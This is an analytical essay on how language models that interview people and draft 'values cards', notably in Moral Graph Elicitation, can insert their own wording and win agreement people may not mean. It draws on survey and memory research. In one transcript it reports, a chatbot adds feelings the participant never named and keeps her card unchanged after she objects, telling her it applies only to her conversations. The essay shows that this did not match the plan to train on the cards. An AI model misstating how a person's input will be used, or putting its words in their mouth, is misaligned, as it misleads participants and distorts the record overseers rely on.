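# When a language model drafts a person's values: suggestion and endorsement

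## What does it mean for a language model to draft someone's values?

Some methods for deciding how AI systems should behave start with an interview. A chatbot presents a person with a hard case, such as a Christian girl asking an AI assistant whether to have an abortion. It asks the person what the assistant should consider in its reply. After several minutes of answers and follow-up questions, the chatbot writes a short text describing what the person cares about in such situations and asks whether the text is right. The text is a *value statement*, and the language model that interviews the person and writes the statement is the *drafting model*.

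The person finishes by accepting, rejecting or correcting the model's draft. They might accept it because it expresses well something they already cared about, because the questions led them to a new view, or because agreeing was easier than objecting. There is little direct evidence on how often each happens in interviews about values, and much of the relevant evidence comes from survey research, psychology and experiments with writing assistants.

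### Moral Graph Elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives a detailed example, a method called Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wrote the paper for the Meaning Alignment Institute, with support from an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. MGE is meant to turn what the public cares about into an *alignment target*, a data structure that engineers can convert into an objective for training a model.

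Developers can already set such an objective in other ways, such as paying workers to compare a model's answers or writing a short list of principles. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the workers are few and their influence is hard to trace, while the principles are too vague to settle a particular case. Letting the public vote on principles does not make them more precise. One earlier exercise produced lines such as "The AI should be fun", and a vote for that line does not show what the voter values. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a good target must meet six criteria, including legitimacy, which means that the people the model affects should recognise and endorse the values in it.

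According to Klingefjord and colleagues, people asked directly for their values mostly answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans. A model can do little with answers like "pro-choice" or "abortion is murder". The researchers want something closer to how a person chooses, and they start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In their example, a person is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The place must be open, and it should allow the intimacy that the person values in friendship. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it matters to the person beyond the choice of restaurant.

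They use this to define an *attentional policy*, a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. Some attentional policies are *constitutive*: the person regards attending to them as part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same sort of choice.

A *values card* presents such a set as a list of things to attend to, with a title and a one-line summary. One card from their study is titled "Igniting Curiosity". According to its summary, ChatGPT should spark genuine curiosity in the user and help the user do the same for others. Its list begins with "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest". The format separates values that a single word would merge. "Honesty", for example, becomes three cards, one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, one about phrasing things so that the listener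 cannot misread them, and one about bodily sensations of openness or constriction while speaking.

Few people would produce a text like that unprompted, so the drafting model asks questions until it can fill in the form. The card therefore differs by design from what the person would have written. Klingefjord and colleagues treat the drafting as a kind of translation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that presents MGE as a case study, describes the method as "filtering out ideological slogans to reveal underlying criteria". "Reveal" implies that the criteria existed before the interview in something like the form on the card. If the interview supplied some of them, the card is partly the model's work, even if the person sincerely approves it.

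To test the method, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and had GPT-4, a model long since surpassed, interview them. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive prompts: a question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card, including people who had opened with a slogan.

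Participants then judged whether one card was wiser than another in a given context. Their judgments produced a *moral graph* with 85 distinct values and 100 links. Each link records that a majority found one value wiser than another in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues list model bias among the method's limitations, but only for the short stories that GPT-4 wrote to help people compare cards, not for the drafting of the cards themselves.

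### Two effects and three questions

A drafting model could go wrong, or at least make a difference, in two ways. A *suggestion effect* occurs when the model's wording changes what a person says or believes. An *endorsement effect* occurs when a person approves a statement because someone offered it for approval, whether or not it fits them. An invented case shows that either effect can occur alone.

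Suppose that Ruth picks the homework question and says at first that a boy must learn to finish what he starts. The chatbot asks whether she has ever seen a child get excited about something. She had not thought of that, and after talking about it for a while, she believes that the boy's curiosity matters more than the homework. The chatbot then drafts a card about curiosity. She reads it closely, strikes out a line she thinks is wrong and approves the rest. The model's wording changed her mind, so there was a suggestion effect. There was no endorsement effect, because she would have refused a card about obedience.

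Now suppose that the chatbot asks Ruth only what she would consider and why. She says several times that the boy must finish what he starts, but the model drafts badly and still gives her the card about curiosity. The card sounds kind and she has been at this for a quarter of an hour, so she presses yes. Her view hasn't changed, and that evening she tells a friend that the boy must finish what he starts, so the card she approved is a false record of her view.

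Whether the model's wording changed the person's statement is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing what people say under different wordings or with different interviewers, and no version is free of influence to serve as the standard. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) gives an example from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which ran an online version alongside its usual face-to-face interviews in 2024. In person, 14% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. Since human interviewers also influence answers, the useful question about a drafting model is how much it changes people's statements and in which direction.

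A person's approval is evidence that a statement fits only if they would have been less likely to approve one that did not. If Ruth would have approved cards about obedience, curiosity and fairness equally readily, we would learn nothing about her values from her approval, even if the card she saw happened to be accurate. Klingefjord and colleagues have a reason to expect people to be more discerning. They argue that a person becomes familiar with a path of attention only by living by the value it belongs to, which makes it harder to claim a value falsely. If they are right, people should also have difficulty with a card that lists things they have never attended to. Researchers could test this prediction by showing people deliberately wrong cards.

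No experiment alone can settle whether a changed statement is a worse one. MGE rests on the idea that people's values improve as they notice what they had overlooked, and participants in the trial said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. On that view, Ruth's change of mind in the first version of the story might show that the interview worked as intended. Someone who wanted a record of what the public thought beforehand would have to count the same change as an error. Anyone who claims that a method provides both improved values and a record of earlier ones should explain which of the two its cards contain.

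These distinctions matter more because the card could affect people other than Ruth. Klingefjord and colleagues propose using the moral graph in training, for instance by rating a model's candidate answers against the highest-ranking value for the situation. A model trained that way could advise many people who never took part. Its legitimacy in advising them would depend on the cards expressing the participants' own values. Being able to say that they do is useful to developers, because only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make the decisions about how to develop and use AI, according to a survey published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

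The same model writes every card, so a habit in its phrasing will not cancel out across participants, whereas many errors would cancel if 500 people each misread a card in their own way. An auditor who traced a winning value back to its source would also find the model's text first, and would need the full conversation to see how much of it came from the participant.

### Who interviews people with language models

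Interviews of this kind have spread quickly in research, mainly because they are cheap. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares chat interviews led by a model with those led by trained but non-expert humans. Answers to the model stayed on topic just as consistently, the researchers found no detectable difference in how specific the answers were, and the model collected more material per minute. These results support using models to collect answers, but they don't show whether a model can write a faithful statement of what someone values. Most current projects do not ask the participant to approve such a statement.

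Anthropic (2025) introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer with a test on 1,250 professionals, whom Claude interviewed for 10 to 15 minutes each about AI in their work. A far larger study followed in the same month. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on conversations with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Anthropic describes three stages: Claude drafts an interview guide that researchers finalise, Claude holds the conversations, and the tool then looks for themes in the answers, which researchers check and interpret. Participants do not approve a summary at any of these stages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that, for the large study, Claude sorted people's answers about what they most wanted from AI.

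There can be no endorsement effect if nobody is asked to endorse a statement. Claude's questions could still have a suggestion effect, and the researchers receive its interpretation of an answer without the speaker having a chance to object. This matters beyond social science because Anthropic says the findings "help shape how we build Claude".

Other projects work from the transcript too. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes an AI interviewer that questioned more than 1,000 people so that researchers could build simulations of them. During the interview, a module summarises what the person has said and draws inferences from it, and the interviewer uses these to form its next questions. A model's account of the person can therefore shape an interview before anyone drafts a final statement. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a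 One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested whether such transcripts help a model predict people's choices. Forty-six adults took part in a one-hour interview led by a model and then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. Predictions from the transcripts did not reliably beat those of a model that knew nothing about the person, or a guess that everyone would give the majority answer. The sample is small, and these interviews were not designed to draw out attentional policies, as MGE's are. But if an hour-long interview does so little to help a model predict a person's choices, a model that drafts someone's values after a few minutes of conversation may have to fill gaps with something other than what the person said.

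Taking part in an interview can also change people's answers even when the model doesn't draft a statement for them. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to different combinations of fixed questions and AI interviews about immigration and tariffs. They instructed the chatbot to avoid leading questions. Answers still became more extreme among people who answered a fixed question, explained themselves to the chatbot and then answered the question again. Giving reasons may have caused this shift by itself, without any suggestion from the model's wording. A researcher who finds a changed view after a value interview therefore cannot attribute the whole change to the draft.

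A smaller group of projects gives respondents something to judge. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, used model-led interviews to ask 466 Americans what gives their lives meaning and 422 French voters about their political choices. They asked respondents to rate how well the content of the interview captured their views, and used a language model to code the transcripts. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, came closer to drafting. In their web survey of 1,800 people, chatbots sorted open answers into categories during the conversation, with the respondent's involvement. The chatbots did moderately well but accepted slightly too many wrong categories, which Barari and colleagues attribute to respondents' tendency to agree. The survey included factual questions, such as a person's occupation, and people presumably know the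 right answer to those better than they know the right wording for a value.

In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), the chatbot wrote a structured synthesis of each conversation, and participants pasted it into a form that asked for the "transcript", though a few pasted parts of the conversation instead. Those who followed the procedure therefore submitted the model's account of their views, although a transcript would normally contain their own words.

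*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied the closest recent parallel to a values card. Twenty people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. A model then inferred their values from the chats, tried to answer questions as they would, and explained its reasoning. The participants judged the results in a two-hour session, and thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The model's inferences agreed moderately with participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire, but tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Twenty people are too few to show how common either result would be. The participants' verdicts were also about what AI can do in general, whereas a participant in MGE approves a particular text, which may then be used to train a model.

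## Where in the interview can the model's words replace the person's?

In MGE, the model that writes the card also restates each answer during the interview, chooses the next question and responds to requests for changes. It looks for a similar card from an earlier interview and writes the stories that participants read when they compare values. Its wording can replace the participant's at any of these points, and at some of them the participant has no way of noticing.

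### Restating and asking

The chatbot usually restates an answer before it asks the next question, which gives the person a chance to correct a misunderstanding. But the next question builds on the restatement, so an error the person doesn't correct can end up in the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot four strategies for choosing questions. It usually starts with similar choices, asking what the person pays attention to when they apply the value they have in mind. If the person offers a slogan or a rule, it can ask about the underlying good that the rule exists to make possible. If the person can't answer, it may ask about a time when they lived by the value. If they have no story to tell, it may ask about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to.

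The chatbot asks all of these questions to get objects of attention for the card. That suits people who already think about their choices in this way. But a person who opposes abortion because God forbids it may feel that she has already given her whole reason when the chatbot asks what good is behind the rule. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, concedes in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value. In those cases, the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". That may well matter to the person, but the interview leaves little room to conclude that someone simply holds a rule.

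The designers sometimes want the model to replace a person's words. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design post that uses the project's earlier name, gives "white supremacy" as an example of a bad value. The chatbot should interview a person who states this value until it finds a relatable motivation, such as "protecting my community", and the person agrees that this was the underlying value. It is hard to tell from the person's agreement whether the motivation was there all along or the chatbot offered a more respectable substitute.

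The same post warns that the chatbot could "lead the witness" by inspiring people with cards that misstate their position, or by planting false values that serve whoever runs the system. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to collect data on this in its trials. The later paper reports how participants felt about their cards, but it does not report any experiment that varied the chatbot's questions or offered people a deliberately wrong card.

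The developers claim on an undated Meaning Alignment Institute page, *Our Tech*, that the chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds". Klingefjord and colleagues describe a different check, in which the model should confirm before drafting a card that the person's attentional policies are constitutive and not merely instrumental. An idea the chatbot has just suggested could pass this check, because people can sincerely care about something that first occurred to them a minute ago. The paper omits the interview prompts and refers readers to the project's open repository, so we can't tell from its account of the four strategies whether the model was instructed to avoid leading questions.

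### The "Religious Adherence" card

Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete conversation, in which a woman chose to answer the question from a Christian girl considering an abortion. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. A language model rated this the most ideological of all the opening answers about abortion. The researchers present the conversation as a success because it moved from that answer to a personal value.

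When the chatbot asked her to describe a difficult decision that her faith had guided, she described one that it hadn't. In college, when she was already a Christian, she had thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot replied that she seemed to have been "torn" between her personal situation and her faith, although she had mentioned no such conflict.

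She then explained that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what stood out about those moments, she wrote that she thinks of how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself. She also recalled how scared and worried she had been, and said she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions. The chatbot turned these answers into a description of how she makes decisions: she pays attention to her own fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcomes. But she had described only the consideration for others as a present habit. The fear and worry were memories, and she had said she did not fully reflect on the outcome at the time.

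She did not correct the summary, and the chatbot moved on to yes-or-no questions. It asked whether "these elements" opened up new possibilities and helped her towards the right path. She answered that "these elements will open up new possibilities" if she remembers to look to the Bible, which helps Christians "continue on the right path". She brought up the Bible herself, but the rest of the phrasing was the chatbot's. The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she replied that it did both, in nearly the same words as the question. People often echo a question when they answer it, and they often agree with what an interviewer suggests, so these answers are weak evidence of how she would have described herself.

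The chatbot then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence". According to its summary, ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The table sets each line of the card beside the conversation.

| Line on the card | Closest thing the participant had written | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | Christians should look to the Bible for guidance. In her one story, her faith had not guided her. | A request for a decision in which her faith had guided her |
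| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | She had been scared and worried in college. Consulting the Bible makes her more confident. | "Loyalty" and "blessing" |
| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | "Do what Jesus would want you to do." | The language of aligning actions with religion, in its first reply and again later |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | An abortion would be murder. In college she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. | The idea that the consequences follow from failing to adhere to one's beliefs |

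The words "loyalty" and "blessing" appear in none of her answers, and the chatbot had not used them earlier. Nothing in the conversation supports choosing those two feelings over others, such as gratitude or relief. They may still fit her, since many religious people would recognise both feelings and her first response to the card was "Yes exactly".

"Align" reached the card less directly. The chatbot used it in its first reply and repeated it in later questions, and the participant adopted it in her last answer before the card appeared. Someone who checked the card against that answer alone would think the word came from her.

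The card omits her concern for how others would feel, although the chatbot had acknowledged it in two replies. This concern was also closer to what MGE looks for than most of what she wrote, since she pays attention to how others would feel and contrasts this with her earlier self-concern. The card also omits the sacredness of life and the baby's pain. Klingefjord and colleagues would expect the interview to drop her verdict on abortion, which they would count as ideological. But the card could now support advice she would reject. If a user believes their religion permits abortion, a model that follows the card would help them act on that belief.

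The general wording has a purpose. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post, the model words the cards to make it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same one. Klingefjord and colleagues write that researchers can tune how specific the cards are, so that the values carry over to new situations. *Check List for Values Cards*, a set of criteria for writing in this format, also warns against being too specific. A card that many people can share will often leave out what distinguished one of them, and this one left out that her religion was Christianity.

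### Her objection

She answered "Yes exactly" but added that the card should apply only if the person is a Christian. She explained that, according to her Bible, other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate her own.

The chatbot could have met this objection by changing "the user's religious beliefs" to "a Christian user's beliefs". MGE lets participants keep editing a card until they are satisfied, but she asked for the change through the chatbot, which defended the draft. It told her that the card was specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It added that ChatGPT would respect other beliefs when talking to people who held them, which was close to what she had just objected to.

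She answered no, and repeated that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked her to think only about her own interactions with ChatGPT and say whether the card reflected what she would want it to consider. She wrote, "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the conversation ended without a revised card.

The reassurance doesn't match what the project planned to do with the cards. In its report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes its goal as a single model that people around the world can all consider wise, and announces a plan to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on values from the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues propose rating a model's answers against the highest-ranking value, and also suggest training a reward model, which scores answers, to prefer those based on values that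 rank higher in the graph. Neither method reserves a participant's card for that participant's own conversations. The researchers mention personalised models only as a possible response to conflicts that the graph cannot resolve.

By the end, the chatbot had also changed its question from what ChatGPT should consider when a Christian girl asks about abortion to what it should consider when talking to the participant herself. Her last answer was a qualified yes to that narrower question, so it cannot count as approval of a card that covers every religious user.

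Her card might never have steered a model, because another card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ranked highest in that part of the graph. But her card entered the graph as a value without the condition she had asked for three times. The format also had no other place for her to add it. Links in the graph have a context, such as "when the user is in distress", that limits where a judgment applies, but a language model writes those contexts from the original questions, and participants see them only when they vote on links.

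One transcript shows that such things can happen, but not how often. This one may be worse than usual, since an opening full of commandments gives the model little to put on a card about attention. But the researchers chose it to illustrate the method, so they evidently did not regard it as a failure. The participant repeatedly resisted the card's scope, which makes it less likely that she would have accepted whatever text she was given, yet she did not object to the two feelings she had never mentioned.

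### Cards from other people's interviews

The transcript does not show whether the model wrote "Religious Adherence" for this woman. Klingefjord and colleagues explain in an appendix that the system drafts a card at the end of the interview, then searches a pool of existing cards before showing the draft to the participant. If it judges that an existing card describes the same value, the participant sees that card instead and answers whether it represents what they care about. So the words "loyalty" and "blessing" might have come from someone else's interview.

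The search works in two stages. The system converts the draft's list of attentional policies into an embedding, a string of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and picks out the nearest cards in the pool. The title and summary play no part in this. A prompted language model then decides whether any of the nearby cards expresses the same value, using four criteria:

- A person following either list would pay attention to exactly the same things.
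- A person who had articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct both.

These strict criteria would do little harm if the model applied them perfectly, but two of them require it to predict how people would react before it has asked anyone. The participant then sees the older card without the draft it replaced, so she can judge whether it describes her well, but not whether her own card described her better. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their matched card, but if participants never saw the alternative, this figure doesn't show whether their own card would have represented them better.

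Suppose Ruth, the invented participant who thinks a boy must finish what he starts, explains that other people need to be able to rely on him. The model drafts a card about reliability. The pool already contains "Inspiring Discipline", a real card from the trial, with lines on role models, strategies and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. If the model wrongly treats the two cards as the same value, Ruth sees only the one about discipline. She might well approve it, since she does believe in discipline, but it leaves out her reason for believing in it, and she doesn't know that the model drafted a card that included that reason.

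Some merging is necessary. If every participant kept a slightly different card, nobody could tell how many people shared a value, and judgments about which value is wiser would be spread over hundreds of near-duplicates. But about 485 of the 500 participants reached a card, and the finished graph has only 85 values. Even if each of those 85 texts came unchanged from a participant's own interview, some 400 people's values appear in wording from someone else's interview or don't appear at all. Klingefjord and colleagues found only 20 distinct values in the 60 conversations where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them, so about 13 people share its text.

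The pool also starts empty, so an early participant is likely to see a card drafted from her own interview. A later participant with a similar view sees the text that the model wrote for the earlier one. If the model chose an odd phrase early in the trial, the matching step could give that phrase to many people whose own interviews would never have led the model to write it.

### Stories about becoming wiser

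After settling on a card, participants compare values that other people have submitted. In MGE, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if they no longer need the second once they have learned to choose by the first. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. Merely shifting focus to something different doesn't count.

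Klingefjord and colleagues found that people could make this comparison when they read a story about someone who had moved from one value to the other. GPT-4 wrote the stories. It was first prompted to group values that might be more and less wise versions of each other. It then set out what both values were "really about", what the person in the story had come to understand about the old value, and how each of its attentional policies changed, and turned this reasoning into a short first-person story. Each participant read three stories on themes close to their own card and was asked whether the person had become wiser. They could answer "not sure".

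In one story, the narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 treated both values as being about achievement and personal growth, which curiosity could drive better than discipline alone. The narrator used to push through routines and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, with no need for discipline or force. GPT-4 added the exhaustion and the astronomy, which are on neither card, and these details make the narrator's change of mind look sensible.

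The opposite story is just as easy to imagine. A man follows his curiosity from astronomy to the guitar to Italian and never gets past the basics of any. Then a strict teacher makes him practise the guitar every morning, and after a year he plays well enough to enjoy it. Many readers would agree that he, too, had become wiser. If the same people would approve both stories, their votes measure how well GPT-4 writes as much as how they rank curiosity and discipline.

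Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback, and they say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. In its earlier count, the Institute dropped only 2 of 71 potential links because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. Agreement on that scale could come from a shared moral judgment, or from participants reading accounts by the same model, each written to make a change of values look like progress.

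A story can affect how values are ranked beyond the votes of the people who read it. MGE ranks the values in its graph with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which passes support along a chain of links. If some participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a story persuades others that a third value improves on curiosity, the third value gains support from both groups, even though the first group may never have seen the story.

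The developers at the Meaning Alignment Institute have recognised a version of this problem. They suggest that a superintelligent system could propose new links for people to check, but only if it cannot produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. The trial did not establish that GPT-4 met this condition.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that participants' own accounts of changing their values, taken from the interviews, might one day replace the generated stories. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card had given such an account, about maturing in her faith and changing her mind on abortion, but her card included none of it.

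## Why do people agree with what an interviewer puts to them?

In the interview that ended with the "Religious Adherence" card, the participant answered two questions in nearly the chatbot's words and approved two feelings she had never mentioned. Human interviewers get such answers too. Psychologists have studied for decades how a question can plant a detail in a witness's memory, and survey researchers know that some people will agree with almost any statement. Sociologists who study conversation have described how hard it is to reject a summary of one's own words.

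### Questions that contain their answers

A *leading question* is one whose wording presupposes or favours one answer. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, found that changing a single verb in a question can change people's answers. They showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents. After each film, the students described what they had seen and answered a list of questions, including one about the cars' speed. Nine students read "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" The other 36 read the same question with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" in place of "hit".

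Students who read "smashed" estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average. The average was 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speeds made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 for a crash at 20 miles per hour and 36.1 for one at 40.

A student who hesitates between 30 and 40 miles per hour might pick the higher number because "smashed" sounds fast, without remembering the accident any differently. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to find out whether the verb also changed the memory. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked all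 the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates did not fully explain the difference. Among students who estimated 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group said they had seen glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

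Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a witness sees can merge in memory with what a question adds later, so that the witness cannot tell where a detail came from. An interviewer who asks about cars that "smashed" has already labelled the accident a smash. The chatbot similarly labelled the MGE participant's story with the word "torn". If someone asked her about that time a week later, she might sincerely remember a conflict. The chatbot's later question about consulting the Bible contained a complete answer, so she only had to say yes.

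But the psychologists could count every report of broken glass as an error because they had the film, whereas there is no record of what the participant felt in college.

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson distinguishes two ways of giving in to an interviewer. A witness *yields* by accepting a detail in a leading question, and *shifts* by changing an answer after the interviewer criticises it. His test, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, counts how often a person does each. It begins with a story containing forty distinct ideas, more than most people can remember. The interviewer asks twenty questions about the story, fifteen of them suggestive, then tells the person that they have made mistakes and asks all the questions again.

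An interviewer's manner seems to affect shifting more than yielding. In Bain and Baxter's *Interrogative Suggestibility* (2000), 56 people took the test with either a friendly or an abrupt interviewer, and those with the abrupt interviewer shifted more. Bain and Baxter suggest that yielding, the first response to leading questions, depends on more stable features of a person's thinking. A polite chatbot may therefore cause little shifting but as much yielding as any other interviewer. Criticism can also cause shifting when the questions are neutral, so removing leading questions would not be enough if the model then argued with the answers.

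When the MGE chatbot defended its draft, it applied a much milder form of the pressure in Gudjonsson's test, because it never told the participant she was wrong. She still moved from "no" to a conditional yes.

People who give in do not always believe what they have accepted. They more often comply with suggestions than believe them, as researchers find by asking afterwards which details they really remember from the story. People are more likely to believe suggestions from the first round of questions, and more likely to be just complying when they change their answers under criticism. Gentle leading questions in a value interview might therefore change someone's view, while arguing over the draft would more often produce agreement the person does not mean.

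### Agreement regardless of content

A participant who sees a finished card has to say whether it fits, and some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers call this tendency *acquiescence*. They cannot detect it from one question, because a person who agrees may simply believe the statement, but they can detect it by giving half of their respondents the statement and the other half its opposite.

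In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, the political scientists Hill and Roberts (2025) report that acquiescence inflated estimates of such beliefs in the United States and China by up to 50%. They asked 53 questions, each in two versions. Most were about rumours and facts, but some were about democratic norms, which are closer to values. The table shows one of these pairs.

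| Statement | Answer in favour of accepting the result | Share who gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose | Agree | 80% |
| Presidential candidates need not accept the outcome of elections if they narrowly lose | Disagree | 52% |

If people answered by content alone, the two shares would match apart from chance, but they differ by 28 points. Let *b* be the percentage who believe that losing candidates should accept the result, and *a* the number of points by which acquiescence raises agreement. The share for the upper statement is *b* + *a* = 80. The share for the lower one is *b* − *a* = 52, because acquiescence there makes people less likely to give the answer that expresses the belief. So *b* = 66 and *a* = 14. The calculation assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both versions, which the researchers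 did not test. It also treats "need not" as the exact opposite of "should", which a careful reader might dispute.

Acquiescence can badly distort estimates of rare views. In the same surveys, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to ensure a correct vote count, but when the statement was reversed to say that they do not, only 12% disagreed. The first wording therefore produces an estimate of support for violence twice as high as the second. For the same reason, a yes to an unusual values card is weaker evidence that the person holds the value than a yes to a card that expresses something most people care about.

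In a 1981 book on survey questions, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser summarised the possible explanations. Agreeing might be a personality trait, a way of deferring to an interviewer of higher status, or a rule of thumb for people who don't know what to answer. Jon Krosnick, another survey researcher, developed the last of these into a wider theory of how respondents save effort. To answer carefully, a person has to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgment and fit it to the options. People who find this too much work settle for an answer that seems good enough, which Krosnick calls *satisficing*. Agreeing is easy because people tend to start by looking for reasons a statement might be true, and almost any reasonable statement has some. People are more likely to satisfice when a question is hard, or when they are tired or have little interest in the answer.

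Approving a card fits that description well. The participant has typed answers for perhaps 15 minutes and now has to compare several lines about what she attends to with her own habits. If she reads "feelings of loyalty" and looks for an occasion when her faith made her feel loyal, she will probably find one. To reject the line, she would have to judge that she does not usually attend to feelings of loyalty, which takes longer.

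How much acquiescence researchers find depends heavily on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a repeat of the American survey on two online panels in August 2025. On the platform that Hill and Roberts had used, answers to the two versions of a question differed by about 12 points on average. On the other panel, which had better respondents, the gap was about 5 points.

Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, but the result reversed when they corrected an error in the records of 14 respondents. On the better panel, education made no difference, and the replication attributes the earlier pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. People who spend 15 minutes writing about abortion or a child's homework are probably more attentive than people clicking through a survey, so 5 points may be a better starting guess than 28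 for the gap in a value interview. But they also have to make a harder judgment than whether a politician said something, which could widen the gap.

### Summaries that invite a yes

Before the card appears, the person has usually confirmed several summaries of their answers. In a 1979 paper, the sociologists John Heritage and Rod Watson called such summaries *formulations*. The speaker, often beginning with "so", gives the gist of what the other person said, keeping part of it, leaving part out and rephrasing the rest.

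Suppose that Ruth, the invented participant from the homework question, tells the chatbot, "My father never finished anything, and we all paid for it." The chatbot replies, "So it sounds like responsibility to your family matters to you." The reply isn't wrong, but it leaves out her father and adds the word "responsibility". To reject it, Ruth would have to work out what was missing, explain it, and imply that the chatbot had misunderstood her. Agreeing is quicker and lets the conversation continue.

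Heritage and Watson argue that a formulation calls on the other speaker to confirm or reject it, and that speakers generally favour confirming. A rejection casts doubt on whether the two have understood each other so far, and they may have to go back over what they have already said. Heritage and Watson worked from conversation transcripts rather than experiments, and they don't estimate how often people confirm a wrong formulation.

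In speech, people who disagree often hesitate or hedge first, and an attentive listener can notice this and try again. A typed "yes" looks the same whether the person wrote it at once or after twenty seconds of doubt, so a chatbot that sees only the text misses one of the usual signs that a summary is slightly off.

Researchers who want a neutral AI interviewer still have it use formulations (restatements of what the participant has said). *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) includes German instructions for such an interviewer. The model must not express its own views or call an answer an important thought, and it may acknowledge an answer only in neutral terms, such as "I understand". But it should occasionally repeat key points to check that it has understood. Whether this is neutral depends on how the model words them. The interviewer that Su and colleagues built quotes the participant's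 own words in its follow-up questions, which leaves less room for the model to substitute its own.

Models may also summarise more than people do. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from software, and found that it put more emphasis on final summaries than human interviewers did. In *Can AI interview?*, the AI interviewers asked more than twice as many questions as the human ones in a similar amount of time. If a model restates an answer before each question, asking more questions also gives people more summaries to confirm.

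*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) includes an exchange in which an interviewee's answer seems to come from a model's guess about what they would say. SparkMe is an AI interviewer that plans its questions by simulating the next few turns, including what the interviewee might say. In one simulation, the model predicted that a lawyer would talk about using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". In the actual interview, it asked the lawyer to think of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning". The lawyer replied that they treat AI as "a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning".

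Another language model was playing the lawyer, and it may have used the phrase earlier in the interview, so the exchange is not evidence of how people behave. But it does show how a prediction can enter an interview. A researcher who read only the reply would think the stress test was the lawyer's own idea.

### Interviews led by language models

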